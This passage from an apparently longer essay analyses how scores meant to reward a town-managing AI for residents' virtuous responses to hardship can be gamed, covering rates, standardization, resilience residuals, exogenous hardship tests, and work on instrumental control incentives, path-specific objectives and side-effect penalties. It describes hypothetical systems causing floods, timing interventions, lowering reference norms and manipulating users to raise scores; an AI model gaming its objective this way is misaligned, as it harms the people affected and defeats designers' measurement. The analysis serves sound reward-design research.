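A peaceful year that scores 0 is treated the same as a year in which everyone behaves badly, so the system gains from any hardship with some chance of a virtuous response. If a peaceful year scores the earlier average instead, the system gains from a hardship in group A and loses from one in group B. This is the q-greater-than-R condition again, with past performance replacing the current rate.

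Giving a peaceful year a score of 1 is the only way to always favour it, but the whole reward then comes from preventing the last hardship. Cutting the town's hardships from 100 to one, drawn at random from the usual mix, leaves the expected score at 0.6. Preventing that last one adds 0.4. A system that cannot realistically prevent every hardship therefore gets no reward for preventing nearly all of them. The convention also gives a perfect virtue score to a town whose residents may be cowards.

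### Small denominators and stopping while ahead

A rate based on a few hardships depends heavily on luck. If people respond virtuously 60% of the time, a street with four hardships has about a 13% chance of a perfect score (0.6⁴), while a street with a hundred has practically none. A ranking of streets will therefore tend to have those with few hardships at both the top and the bottom, even if everyone in town is equally virtuous.

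Schwappach and colleagues compared only hospitals with at least 100 cases over five years, which left 61 of 143. They plotted each hospital's death rate against its caseload, with wider limits for chance variation at smaller hospitals. They also used a statistical model with shrinkage, which pulls each hospital's estimate towards the average, most strongly where there are few cases.

A simple form of shrinkage for the town would add ten imaginary hardships and six imaginary virtuous responses to every record, making the score (S + 6)/(H + 10). A peaceful year would score 0.6, and one hardship met well would score about 0.64 instead of 1. But this again gives a reason to want more hardship. In a village of only group A members, ten hardships would give an expected score of 15/20 = 0.75, while a hundred would give 96/110, or about 0.87, because the extra hardships would bring the score closer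 to the villagers' true rate of 0.9.

A system that can choose when the hardships end has a further advantage. Suppose a street has a blocked culvert and two storms are due this year, each of which will flood the street unless the system clears the culvert first. The residents have a 60% chance of responding virtuously to each flood. If the system never clears the culvert, the street's expected rate is 0.6. If the system waits for the first flood and clears the culvert only when the residents respond well, there is a 60% chance that the street finishes the year with a perfect score. Otherwise, the second flood gives it a 60% chance of reaching one out of two. The expected rate is

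0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.72.

With three storms, the best strategy of this kind yields 0.76. The system raises the score by protecting residents after a success and leaving them exposed after a failure, even though they respond no better than before. As a result, the people who coped badly with the first flood get another. Fixing the end of the scoring year in advance would not solve this, because the system still controls the culvert.

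Mathematicians have studied a purer version, the Chow–Robbins game. A player tosses a fair coin, stops whenever she likes and receives the proportion of heads so far. One strategy is to stop if the first toss is heads and otherwise continue until heads equal tails, which eventually happens with probability 1. This earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average, even though the coin is fair. Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, calculated that the best strategy earns about 0.793. The player should stop with one head and no tails but continue with two heads and one tail, and stop with five heads and three tails but continue with six and four. They determined the best decision at all but seven positions in the first 1,000 tosses, and *On the Sn/n-Problem* (2019) showed that the player should stop at all seven.

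After n tosses, the player should stop when the proportion of heads is above roughly 0.5 + 0.42/√n. This threshold falls from 0.542 after 100 tosses to 0.504 after 10,000. By then the player gains little by choosing when to stop, so the trick works best when each score is based on few events.

### Pooled rates and averages of each person's rate

Combining records gives larger denominators. Suppose the system uses the culvert strategy on a hundred streets with two storms each. On average, people on sixty streets respond well to the first flood, and those streets don't flood again. The other forty streets flood a second time, and people on 24 of them respond well to the second flood. The town then has 84 virtuous responses to 140 floods, a pooled rate of 0.6, so the strategy doesn't raise the score. But if the designers average the rates of the individual streets, the town scores 0.72.

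The same choice arises with individuals. A pooled rate divides everyone's virtuous responses by everyone's hardships, so people who face more hardship have more influence on the score. Averaging each person's rate gives everyone equal influence, so the two methods can rank policies differently. Suppose a carer faces eight hardships in a year and responds well to two, while a student faces two and responds well to one, and the system can provide counselling for only one of them.

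| Policy | Carer | Student | Pooled rate | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counselling | 2/8 | 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Counselling for the carer | 4/8 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counselling for the student | 2/8 | 2/2 | 0.40 | 0.625 |

Helping the carer produces two more virtuous responses, so it raises the pooled rate more. Helping the student produces only one more, but it raises the average of the personal rates more, because each of her hardships counts for half of her personal rate.

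Researchers who measure the impact of scientific papers have argued over the same choice. They score a research group by comparing its papers' citations with the averages for their fields. *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre* (2010) defends dividing the group's average citation rate by the average for its fields, against critics who wanted to calculate a ratio for each paper and then average the ratios. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that opinion now seems to favour the critics' method, though some researchers still defend the other.

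One argument for averaging is consistency. If two groups of equal size each gain an identical member, their ranking should not change. *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010) points out that averaging satisfies this condition and pooling does not. Suppose two streets have the same number of residents. One has three virtuous responses to four hardships (0.75), and the other has 14 virtuous responses to 20 hardships (0.70). If each street gains a newcomer who responds badly to ten hardships, the pooled rates become 3/14, or about 0.21, and 14/30, or about 0.47, which puts the second street ahead. If the streets were ranked by the average of their residents' rates, the newcomers could not change their order.

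What a system can gain under each method also matters for a virtue score. Suppose the town's 100 hardships each fall on a different person. If every member of group A who has met a hardship meets a second one, the pooled rate rises to 0.70, but the average of each person's rate stays at 0.60, because each of them still responds well 90% of the time. Averaging therefore removes one incentive to add hardship. But the system can still gain by choosing who enters the average. If it spares twenty people in group B their hardship, they have no rate and drop out, and both the average and the pooled rate rise to 0.675. Sparing twenty people in group A instead lowers the average to 0.525.

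The designers could prevent this by keeping these 100 people in the average and giving a score of 1 to anyone without hardship. Sparing twenty people in group A would then raise the score from 0.60 to 0.62, and sparing twenty in group B would raise it to 0.74. With at most one hardship per person, this score is the share of people who did not respond badly to a hardship. That may be a sensible target for a town, but it gives the same credit for someone who shows courage in a flood as for someone who was never in one. And when somebody faces several hardships, the system again gets the reward for prevention only if it prevents them all.

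### The count, net and rate scores compared

The table shows how creating or preventing twenty hardships changes the town's expected scores, using the pooled rate and, for the net score, v = 0.8 and c = 1. Residents respond virtuously to average hardships 60% of the time and to easy ones 90% of the time. The well-met hardships are group A, and the badly met ones are group B.

| Change | Count score | Net score | Rate score |
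|---|---|---|---|
| Creating twenty average hardships | +12 | −10.4 | 0 |
| Creating twenty easy hardships | +18 | −5.6 | +0.05 |
| Preventing twenty well-met hardships | −18 | +5.6 | −0.075 |
| Preventing twenty badly met hardships | −6 | +15.2 | +0.075 |

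## Comparing the response with what was expected

The rate score treats every hardship alike, so a leaking roof counts as much as the death of a child. People usually find it harder to respond well to severe hardships, so a town's rate can rise just because it had a milder year. To correct for this, the designers can compare the residents' responses with how other people usually respond to the same hardships, using either a ratio or a difference.

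### Observed over expected responses

Suppose that 60 of the town's 100 hardships are mild and 40 are severe. In a reference population, such as a group of similar towns, people respond virtuously to 80% of mild hardships and 30% of severe ones. The expected number of virtuous responses in the town is therefore

0.8 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 60.

The residents responded virtuously 60 times, so the town scores 60/60 = 1. If the next year brings 90 mild hardships and 10 severe ones, and residents respond to each kind as people do elsewhere, they will respond virtuously 72 + 3 = 75 times. The crude rate rises from 0.60 to 0.75, although nobody responds any better. The expected number also rises to 75, so the ratio of observed to expected responses stays at 1. This assumes that the severity grades are accurate, since overstating severity would lower the expected number.

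The correction works perfectly here because the residents match the reference population at both levels of severity. Now suppose a course raises the residents' response rate for severe hardships from 30% to 40%. A neighbouring town runs the same course with the same results, but has a much harsher year.

| | Mild hardships | Severe hardships | Observed responses | Expected responses | Observed over expected |
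|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town | 60 | 40 | 64 | 60 | 1.07 |
| Neighbouring town | 10 | 90 | 44 | 35 | 1.26 |

People in the two towns respond identically, but the neighbouring town scores higher because more of its hardships are severe, and residents handle severe hardships unusually well. A system that maximized this score would have a reason to turn mild hardships into severe ones. In general, one more hardship raises the score when the residents' chance of responding well to it, divided by the reference population's chance, is above the current score. For a severe hardship in the town, this ratio is 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which is above the current score of 1.07.

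### Direct and indirect standardization

Statisticians call this method indirect standardization, because it applies the reference population's response rates to each town's own mix of hardships. Direct standardization instead applies each town's own response rates to one fixed mix. If the fixed mix is 60% mild and 40% severe, both towns score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, as they should.

Susmann and D'Alessandro explain the difference between direct and indirect standardization using American football kickers, some of whom face longer kicks or worse weather than others. Direct standardization estimates how often a kicker would have succeeded if he had taken every kick in the league. Indirect standardization estimates how often his own kicks would have succeeded if the league had randomly reassigned them among the kickers likely to take kicks like those. The direct method allows a ranking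 because it compares all kickers on the same kicks, while the indirect method shows only whether a kicker did better or worse than expected on his own.

They applied direct and indirect standardization to 9,786 kicks by 46 players between 2013 and 2023, adjusting for distance, stadium, playing surface, temperature, wind and whether the kick came in the last 30 seconds. Tyler Bass's directly standardized success rate was higher than his actual rate, which suggests that his kicks were harder than average. His indirect result compares him mainly with kickers who faced similar conditions, such as Stephen Gostkowski, whose home stadium also had artificial turf. Phil Dawson, who usually played on grass, counts for less in that comparison. Dawson came last in the direct ranking, but the uncertainty was too large to reliably separate him from many of the others.

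Direct standardization also needs data on every kind of kick, and a coach may never let a weak kicker attempt a long one. Similarly, a town that had no severe hardships has no response rate for them, so the direct method cannot give it a score. If the town had one severe hardship, that event would determine 40% of its score. The town would score 0.88 if somebody met it well and 0.48 if nobody did. The indirect method avoids this because it only needs the reference population's rates for the kinds of hardship that occurred.

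To find out whether a town is doing better than expected, an institution can therefore use the indirect method, even with few severe cases. It should use the direct method to rank towns, or to compare the plans of a system that can change the mix of hardships. Both methods correct only for differences that someone has recorded. Neither helps if hardships of a given severity move from group B to group A, unless the designers also standardize over groups of people.

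### From a ratio to a residual

The ratio of observed to expected is still undefined in a year without hardship, because it is 0/0. The designers can avoid this by subtracting the expected number from the observed one, which gives 0 − 0 = 0. Statisticians call this difference a residual. Resilience researchers use residuals for individuals, who often face many hardships at once, from bereavements to daily irritations, and whose mental health reflects their combined effect.

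Kalisch and colleagues describe the method using an imaginary study in which young adults report online every three months for several years. Participants report which of 27 life events they experienced in the past three months, and on how many of the past seven days they met each of 58 daily hassles. The researchers put the two counts on a common scale and average them to get each person's exposure, E. They measure mental health problems, P, with a symptom questionnaire, and average E and P separately over three consecutive reports to smooth out short-term fluctuations.

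They then fit a line that predicts P from E across the whole group. This line is the norm, since it shows how many problems people in the group usually have at each level of exposure. A person's stressor reactivity score is her actual P minus the P that the line predicts for her. A positive score means she has more problems than is normal for her exposure, and a negative score suggests resilience.

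Suppose the line for the invented town is P = 3 + E, where E is the number of hardships a resident faced this year and P is her number of symptoms. In the earlier example, the carer faced eight hardships and the student faced two.

| Resident | Hardships | Expected symptoms | Actual symptoms | Stressor reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | 8 | 11 | 9 | −2 |
| Student | 2 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Retired neighbour | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

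The student has fewer symptoms than the carer, but the carer is more resilient given what she has been through. An earlier formula divided the change in a person's mental health problems by their exposure. It would give no result for the neighbour, and an extreme one for someone with a small change in symptoms and almost no exposure. The residual avoids both problems because the line predicts a number of symptoms even for someone without hardship.

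One objection is that it makes no sense to call someone resilient if she has faced no adversity. Kalisch and colleagues reply that a person with little exposure now may have more later in the study, and that any cut-off would be arbitrary because problems rise steadily with exposure. They recommend repeating each analysis with the most exposed two-thirds of participants and accepting the main result only if the repeat analysis points the same way. This is a reasonable check on a finding about a group, but it does not show whether the retired neighbour would cope well with a flood.

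### When more hardship improves the residual

Kalisch and colleagues designed the score to find out what protects people's mental health. If a system instead tried to minimize residents' stressor reactivity, it could do so by adding hardship for anyone who copes better than the norm. Suppose the carer has 3 symptoms in a year without hardship and 0.75 more for each hardship, while the line rises by 1. Each extra hardship then lowers her stressor reactivity by 0.25. Sparing her all eight hardships would remove six symptoms but raise her score from −2 to 0, so the system would appear to have made her less resilient. The line rises by the same amount whether a storm, the resident herself or the system caused the hardship.

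Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship creates a similar incentive even when everybody copes equally well. Suppose that people cope well with a few hardships but badly with many. Three equal groups of residents face no hardships, four hardships and eight hardships, and have 4, 5 and 12 symptoms per person. The best-fitting straight line is again P = 3 + E, which predicts 3, 7 and 11 symptoms, so the residents' stressor reactivity is +1, −2 and +1. The system could improve a person's score by three points by giving her four hardships instead of none, even though she would have one more symptom.

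Researchers can reduce this problem by fitting a curve where it describes the data better. The method also requires a real relation between exposure and symptoms. Without one, everyone would have the same expected number of symptoms, and the stressor reactivity score would only measure mental health. If the relation is weak, the correction is small. With a straight-line fit and a correlation of r between exposure and symptoms, the score's correlation with symptoms is √(1 − r²). If r is 0.3, this is about 0.95, so the score ranks people almost as their symptoms alone would.

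### What studies have found with the score

*Psycho-social factors associated with mental resilience in the Corona lockdown* (Veer, Riepenhausen and colleagues, 2021) used residuals to look for characteristics that protect mental health. It analysed data from 15,790 adults who answered an online survey in 24 languages between 22 March and 19 April 2020. Participants reported their symptoms over the past two weeks, along with general stressors such as family conflicts and pandemic stressors such as losing social contact. The researchers weighted each stressor by how burdensome the participant found it.

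People who tended to view difficult situations positively had fewer symptoms than their exposure predicted. Adding this tendency to background characteristics explained about 6 percentage points more of the variation in resilience. The strongest predictor was people's belief that they recover easily from stress, but Veer and colleagues note that the questions about recovery resemble the questions about symptoms. The survey also relied on volunteers and took place only once, so it cannot establish that a positive outlook protects people. Those who already feel well may find it easier to be positive.

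Petri-Romão, Martínez-Alés and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience changes and occupational resilience factors among healthcare workers*, surveyed 2,422 Spanish health-care workers in spring 2020, 1,827 in early 2021 and 538 in spring 2022. They measured exposure as the share of up to 17 work and pandemic stressors each person had faced. To track resilience over time, they fitted one norm across all three surveys for the people with complete data (222 for depressive symptoms and 234 for general distress).

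Symptoms fell over the two years, but so did exposure to stressors, and average stressor reactivity stayed about the same. Someone looking only at symptoms might have concluded that the workers had become more resilient, when they may have had less to cope with. Petri-Romão and colleagues say the fall in exposure fully accounts for the fall in symptoms. That is probably too strong, because a sample this small could miss a modest change in resilience, and most of the original participants had dropped out.

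Their larger analyses also bear on the idea that hardship builds character. Workers with more exposure in spring 2020 tended to have slightly higher stressor reactivity later, which means they coped worse. The researchers looked for a curved relation, which might have indicated that moderate stress toughened people, and found none. However, the effect of early exposure was small. It was not significant among people with complete data, and it disappeared once the analysis included colleagues' support, trust in the workplace and people's belief in their ability to recover. The study therefore does not support the view that early hardship made these workers more resilient, and it provides only weak evidence that hardship made them less resilient.

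### Keeping the norm fixed

In each of these studies, researchers fitted the norm to the participants themselves, which can hide changes that everyone shares. If a programme removed two symptoms from every resident of the town, the refitted line would fall from 3 + E to 1 + E, and the average score would still be zero. A shared decline would be just as hard to see. Participants in the lockdown survey had an average symptom score of 15.5, compared with 9.7 and 8.3 in two earlier European samples, but their average residual was zero because the norm was fitted to the same people during the lockdown.

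The solution is to estimate the norm before the programme begins and then keep it fixed. Measured against the original line, everybody in the town would score two points lower after the programme. Kalisch and colleagues similarly use the line from the first nine months for the rest of their imaginary study.

von Boros, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *resiLIR HCP*, used a fixed norm in a randomized trial. They assigned 118 health-care professionals to a six-week online programme of exercises in self-care and self-compassion, and 116 to a waiting list. To keep any effect of the programme out of the norm, they estimated it only from data collected before the programme began. They added initial data from two related trials, one with 236 members of the general population and one with 215 students, to make the norm more reliable. A norm based on the health-care professionals alone gave similar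 results.

The programme had no significant effect on stressor reactivity when the researchers compared everyone assigned to the two groups (estimated difference −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.08). When they included only the 45 programme participants who had completed at least 10 of the 28 exercises, stressor reactivity just after the programme was 0.34 lower than among 84 people on the waiting list, but the difference was no longer significant three months later.

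People who complete the exercises may be more motivated or have more free time than those who give up, so the second comparison is weaker evidence. Only 43.2% of the programme group completed enough exercises to qualify, and 30.5% never opened the programme. The trial does not show that offering people the programme makes them more resilient. The fixed norm holds everyone to the same standard, but it cannot correct for people who do not take part.

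A study with a control group may still need a fixed norm. Suppose that everyone in the town faces 8 hardships and has 11 symptoms, as the line predicts. A programme then reduces half the residents to 4 hardships and 5 symptoms, while the others stay the same. The original line predicts 7 symptoms for the treated residents, so they score −2 and the others score 0. But a line fitted to the new data passes through both groups and gives everybody a score of 0, so the scores no longer show the programme's benefit.

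Maas, Hachenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Study protocol*, plan to fit the norm to all the participants in their analysis, including those who received the treatment. They will give about half of 109 university students the diabetes drug metformin for 12 weeks and the others a placebo, to study whether a less permeable blood-brain barrier makes people more resilient. If the drug lowers symptoms equally at every level of exposure and leaves exposure unchanged, the comparison between the two groups will still be accurate. But the average score of all the students could not show an improvement. This matters less for Maas and colleagues, who mainly want to explain differences between individuals, than it would for a town that wants to know whether its residents are doing better.

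A system trying to raise its score also has a reason to lower the norm. If it also runs services in the reference towns, it could cut counselling there so that people respond virtuously to only 20% of severe hardships instead of 30%. The expected number of responses in the original town would fall from 60 to 56, and its score would rise from 1 to 60/56, about 1.07. Nobody in the town would have responded better, and people elsewhere would be worse off. The designers therefore need to take the norm from people the system cannot affect, or from a period before it began to act.

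A fixed norm can become outdated. Among the Spanish health-care workers, the correlation between exposure and depressive symptoms fell from 0.37 in the first survey to 0.23 in the third, perhaps because different people took part. For their main analyses, Petri-Romão and colleagues fitted a separate norm to each survey, which suited each sample better but made the average residual zero in every survey. For the town, designers could instead update the norm using places that the system does not serve.

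### Coping well without responding virtuously

Stressor reactivity measures how well people cope, which is only part of what a virtue score should cover. Compassion is itself painful, as Hurka points out, so a score based on symptoms could count against a resident who sits up with a dying friend and favour one who ignores her neighbours' troubles. A system that tried to minimize stressor reactivity might succeed by encouraging indifference.

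Kalisch and colleagues suggest, however, that researchers could extend the residual method from symptoms to outcomes such as academic success or social competence. The town's designers could count compassionate acts, estimate how many such acts people usually perform when their neighbours face a given amount of hardship, and give credit for any above that number. This answers the objection in principle, but someone would still have to judge which acts were compassionate. The relation between hardship and compassionate acts might also be harder to model, since people may help more when a few neighbours are in trouble and less when the whole street is overwhelmed.

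### When people report their own hardships

All of these studies relied on people's own reports of their exposure, and mood can affect what people remember. Suppose the student feels so low that she lists four hardships instead of two. The line then predicts the 7 symptoms she has, so her score improves from +2 to 0. The carer may make the opposite mistake and leave out two hardships because they hardly troubled her. Her expected symptoms then fall from 11 to 9, so her score worsens from −2 to 0 and the two women appear equally resilient.

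Kalisch and colleagues acknowledge that people may leave out events that did not upset them. They recommend short reporting periods, clear instructions and some training, and they ask whether an event happened before asking how stressful it was. Counting events, as Petri-Romão and colleagues did, reduces the influence of mood compared with weighting each event by how bad it felt, as Veer and colleagues did. But mood can still affect which events people remember. Even random reporting errors flatten the fitted line. The line then underestimates the expected response to heavy exposure, so residents who have been through the most look less resilient than they are.

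## Counting only hardship the system did not cause

Dividing by hardships, or comparing responses with a norm, still lets a system raise its score by adding hardships that residents handle unusually well. The other half of the proposed repair removes this incentive by excluding any hardship the system caused. If the system bursts 50 pipes in group A, neither those hardships nor the 45 virtuous responses to them count, and the town's score stays at 60/100. The hardships that still count are exogenous, meaning they come from outside the system. The designers have to decide what "outside" means, because a hardship can depend on a system in several ways.

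### Three meanings of exogenous

The designers could use any of three tests:

- **The act test:** no act of the system brought the hardship about.
- **The influence test:** the hardship would have happened whatever the system did or failed to do.
- **The baseline test:** the hardship would have happened if the system had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing or continuing past practice.

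The tests give different results for the blocked culvert. Suppose the system sends no crew and the street floods. Under the act test, the flood is exogenous because the system did nothing, so this test still rewards neglect. Under the influence test, it is not exogenous, because a crew would have prevented it. Under the baseline test, it is exogenous if the baseline is doing nothing, but not if the baseline is past practice and the council used to clear its culverts every autumn.

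Some hardships have two causes, each sufficient by itself. Suppose the system opens a sluice gate above a street on the same night that the river bursts its banks and would have flooded the street anyway. The act test excludes this flood because the system's act was enough to cause it. The other two tests include it because the street would have flooded with the gate shut. Including the flood is acceptable if the aim is to remove an incentive, since opening the gate did not increase the number of floods, but it is a poor way to assign blame.

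The same case is more troubling with two systems. Suppose the town's system and a separate water company each open a gate, and either gate alone would have flooded the street. Neither act made a difference given the other, so both scores include the flood. The two could therefore gain by coordinating, even though neither could gain by opening its gate alone. To prevent this, the designers would need a joint baseline in which both gates stay shut.

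The third case is a job loss several steps away from the system's decision. The system cancels a housing repairs contract, the builder lays off his crew, the café beside his yard loses its customers, and a waitress loses her job. Someone applying the act test has to decide how far to trace the chain, and whether the café owner's choice breaks it. The influence test excludes the job loss however long the chain is. The result of the baseline test depends on whether the contract would have continued. The job loss is not exogenous if past practice was to renew the contract every year, but it is exogenous if doing nothing would have let the contract lapse.

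| Hardship | Act test | Influence test | Baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood from a culvert the system left blocked | Exogenous | Not exogenous | Depends on the baseline |
| Flood with two sufficient causes | Not exogenous | Exogenous | Exogenous |
| Waitress's job loss | Depends how far one traces the chain | Not exogenous | Depends on the baseline |

A system could also disguise its part in a hardship, but that is a problem with the records, which a later section covers.

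### How life-event researchers judge independence

Psychologists have sorted hardships by cause for decades to learn whether bad events make people depressed or depressed people help bring about bad events. From the 1970s, George Brown and Tirril Harris used a long interview, the Life Events and Difficulties Schedule, in which researchers rate how far each event was independent of the person's own actions. *Measuring Life Events and Their Association With Clinical Disorder* (Spence, Bunn and colleagues, 2015) describes the scale. Losing a job because the employer went bankrupt is rated totally independent, illnesses nearly totally independent, dealings with close friends and family possibly independent, and intentional acts not independent. A separate category covers events that are part of the depression itself, such as admission to a psychiatric hospital.

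These ratings have proved useful. In 1991, the psychologist Constance Hammen proposed that people with depression generate some of their own stress, for example by arguing with others or putting off important work. The University of Rochester's *Vicious cycle* describes a later analysis of 95 longitudinal studies with 38,228 participants. Mental disorders predicted dependent events, which the person had contributed to, more strongly than independent ones. There would be no reason to expect this difference if raters had sorted the events arbitrarily.

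Twin studies point the same way. *Non-random patterns in the co-occurrence and accumulation of adverse life events* (Evers, Borsboom and colleagues, 2026) estimates that genetic differences account for 31–45% of the variation in dependent events and 7–18% of the variation in independent ones. Spence and colleagues had reported genetic influence only on events that were not independent, so the newer estimates make the division between the two kinds look less clean. Part of the genetic influence on independent events may come from how people describe their lives, since Evers and colleagues note that heritability is higher for self-reported events than for events that others rate objectively.

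Evers and colleagues also question the division itself. A checklist may class every road accident as independent, even when the driver was reckless. They analysed yearly surveys from Switzerland and Australia and found links between events of both kinds. Each additional event in one year was associated with a rate of events about 17% higher the next year. They treat this as a descriptive pattern, because lasting differences between people and households predicted events more strongly than earlier events did, and because unhappy people may report more events.

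Even so, the pattern suggests that excluding the town's floods would not exclude all the hardship that followed from them. Suppose the system floods twenty residents who would otherwise average half a hardship each next year. If the whole 17% were causal, they would average 0.585 instead, or about 1.7 extra hardships across the group. A rater who considered those later hardships one at a time might class a lost job or a separation as unrelated to the system, and so not exclude it.

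The designers cannot use the ratings as they are, because life-event researchers rate whether an event was independent of the person who suffered it, and a virtue score must be based on whether the event was independent of the system.

| Hardship | Independent of the resident? | Independent of the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning destroys a resident's roof | Yes | Yes |
| An employer goes bankrupt after the system cancels its contract | Yes | No |
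| A resident quarrels with an old friend | No | Yes |
| A resident ignores a confusing letter from the system and loses her benefits | No | No |

However, they could borrow the method and have trained raters judge the system's part in each hardship from the surrounding circumstances. This would take a lot of work. Spence and colleagues report that Brown and Harris's interview takes one to two hours, and up to 16 hours with full rating and checking. At 16 hours each, a hundred residents with one hardship apiece could require 1,600 hours of work a year.

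### When the system influences almost everything

If the system were powerful enough, even perfect raters would have few hardships left to count. *Interpersonal stress generation among young adolescents* defines dependent events as those that depend at least in part on the person's behaviour. If the designers apply that standard to the system, most of the town's hardships depend on it. The system decides where rainwater goes. It also affects illness through home care and damp housing, and family quarrels through late benefit payments.

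Suppose only eight of the 100 hardships would have happened whatever the system did, most of them deaths from untreatable disease. A score based on those eight would typically vary by about 17 percentage points by chance, compared with about 5 points for a score based on all 100. It would also measure how people respond to bereavement but not to floods. The score would become less informative about the residents as the system ran more services.

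The baseline test avoids this, because the number of hardships that would occur under a baseline policy does not shrink as the system becomes more powerful. Before the system acts, the designers can make a fixed list of the hardships that the baseline policy would lead to. In the town, this list contains the usual 100, fifty in each group. The score is the number of virtuous responses to listed hardships, divided by 100. If the system bursts fifty pipes, the resulting hardships are not on the list.

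### Tracing the incentive through a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to check whether a redesign of this kind removes an incentive. It represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a set of points joined by arrows that run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. One point stands for the decision, one or more for the utility that the decision-maker tries to maximize, and the rest for other features of the situation. The paper uses "exogenous" in a related sense, for background factors that the model leaves unexplained. In a model of the town, rainfall could be exogenous, while a flood would depend on both the rainfall and the state of the drains.

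Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Its choice of posts affects clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The program may get more clicks by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. They call this an instrumental control incentive, because controlling the user's opinions is a means to more clicks.

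To test for such an incentive on a variable X, imagine that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while everything else stays as it is under the best policy. If the expected utility changes, for every policy that is optimal, the decision-maker has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, the condition is

E[U with X as under decision d] ≠ E[U].

For example, suppose the town's system can either leave the town alone or add fifty hardships in group A. Under the plain rate, its best choice is to add them, for an expected score of 105/150 = 0.70. If the hardships were instead as they would have been had the system left the town alone, the score would be 0.60. Because these scores differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on hardship.

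Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The count score has such a path:

action → hardships → virtuous responses → score.

Dividing by H leaves that path in place and adds another:

action → hardships → score.

The division changes the formula at the end of the path but removes no arrows. Whether the system gains depends on the numbers. If its only option were to double every kind of hardship, the rate would stay at 0.60 and the incentive would disappear. The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

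A fixed hardship set removes the arrow from the system's action to the hardships that count, so the expected score is 0.60 whether or not the system bursts the pipes. Everitt and colleagues propose a similar change to the recommender, rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The recommender is still rewarded for choosing posts the user would like, but not for changing the user. This works only if the prediction concerns the original user. The town's list has the same weakness, because if the designers update it with hardships the system has caused, the system's action again affects which hardships count.

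### Path-specific objectives

A fixed list does not cut every path through hardship. In an earlier example, cutting off the power on a flooded street raised the residents' chance of responding virtuously from 30% to 90%. Suppose the flood is on the list and the power cut is not. The system still gains by cutting the power, because the extra hardship improves the response to the listed one. The path now runs

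action → unlisted hardship → response to a listed hardship → score.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general solution. They divide the world into ordinary features and "delicate" ones, for which it is hard to specify a reward and which a motivated system could easily manipulate. They train a system to maximize only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate features. They calculate the reward for an action using the values the delicate features would have had under a default action. In the flooded street, the designers would estimate how residents would have responded with the power on. That estimate would be 30% whether or not the system cut the power, so the system would gain nothing by cutting it.

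Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1 and taking the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, the town's system could organize volunteers or open shelters after a flood without having a reason to cause one.

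Designers can choose the default values in three ways. The best, according to Farquhar and colleagues, is to simulate what would happen under a trustworthy policy, perhaps the town's old schedule for clearing drains. If that isn't possible, designers can use a rule for how the delicate feature usually changes, such as the town's long-term trend in hardship. The simplest way is to hold the feature at its current value, which means assuming that next year's hardships will be the same as this year's. Whichever method they choose, the default values must not depend on anything the system's action affects.

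Nobody observes how the residents would have responded with the power on. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can identify path-specific effects over a single step, but not over several. For several steps, designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how the parts of the situation are related. A fixed list is easier to use, but the system can still affect the measured hardship through people's responses.

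### No incentive to cause harm, but no protection from it

A system with no reason to cause hardship may still cause it by accident or as a by-product. Suppose the system ends drain maintenance and spends the savings on the courses that raise group B's response rate from 30% to 50%. The score for the 100 listed hardships rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but the lack of maintenance causes thirty floods that are not on the list. The floods did not help raise the score, so the system had no instrumental control incentive to cause them. Because they are not on the list, they don't lower the score either.

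Everitt and colleagues state that their definition does not cover side effects. Every optimal policy might change a variable in the same way, but there is no instrumental control incentive on that variable if the change does not affect the utility. Farquhar and colleagues add that removing the incentive makes a delicate feature safe only if the feature is "stable", meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable feature to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

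They tested this in a simulation where programs recommended articles to users, who became more interested in the topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But the drift did not stop, and even a program that recommended articles at random caused some. Hardship in the town is unstable in the same way, because homes flood if nobody clears the drains, whatever the reason for the neglect.

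The designers therefore need something that directly discourages the system from causing hardship. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from an agent's reward at each step:

reward − β × deviation from a baseline.

The number β determines how heavily side effects weigh against the task. In the town, the deviation could be the number of unlisted hardships. Each virtuous response to a listed hardship adds 0.01 to the score. If a hardship is 1.25 times as bad as a virtuous response is good, as in the earlier examples with v = 0.8 and c = 1, then β should be 0.0125. Ending drain maintenance would then subtract 30 × 0.0125 = 0.375 from the score, far more than the 0.10 that the courses add.

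The penalty has to grow with the amount of harm. Krakovna and colleagues examined a common measure based only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline. This penalty reaches its maximum once the agent does something irreversible, so an agent that breaks a hundred vases gets the same penalty as one that breaks a single vase. In their tests, agents with this penalty took a shortcut that pushed a box into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it, instead of moving it somewhere less harmful. They avoided the problem by basing the penalty on how many situations, or how much future reward, the agent had put out of reach. Similarly, if a town fined its system a fixed sum for causing any hardship, the fine would give the system no reason to stop after causing one flood.

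### Choosing the baseline

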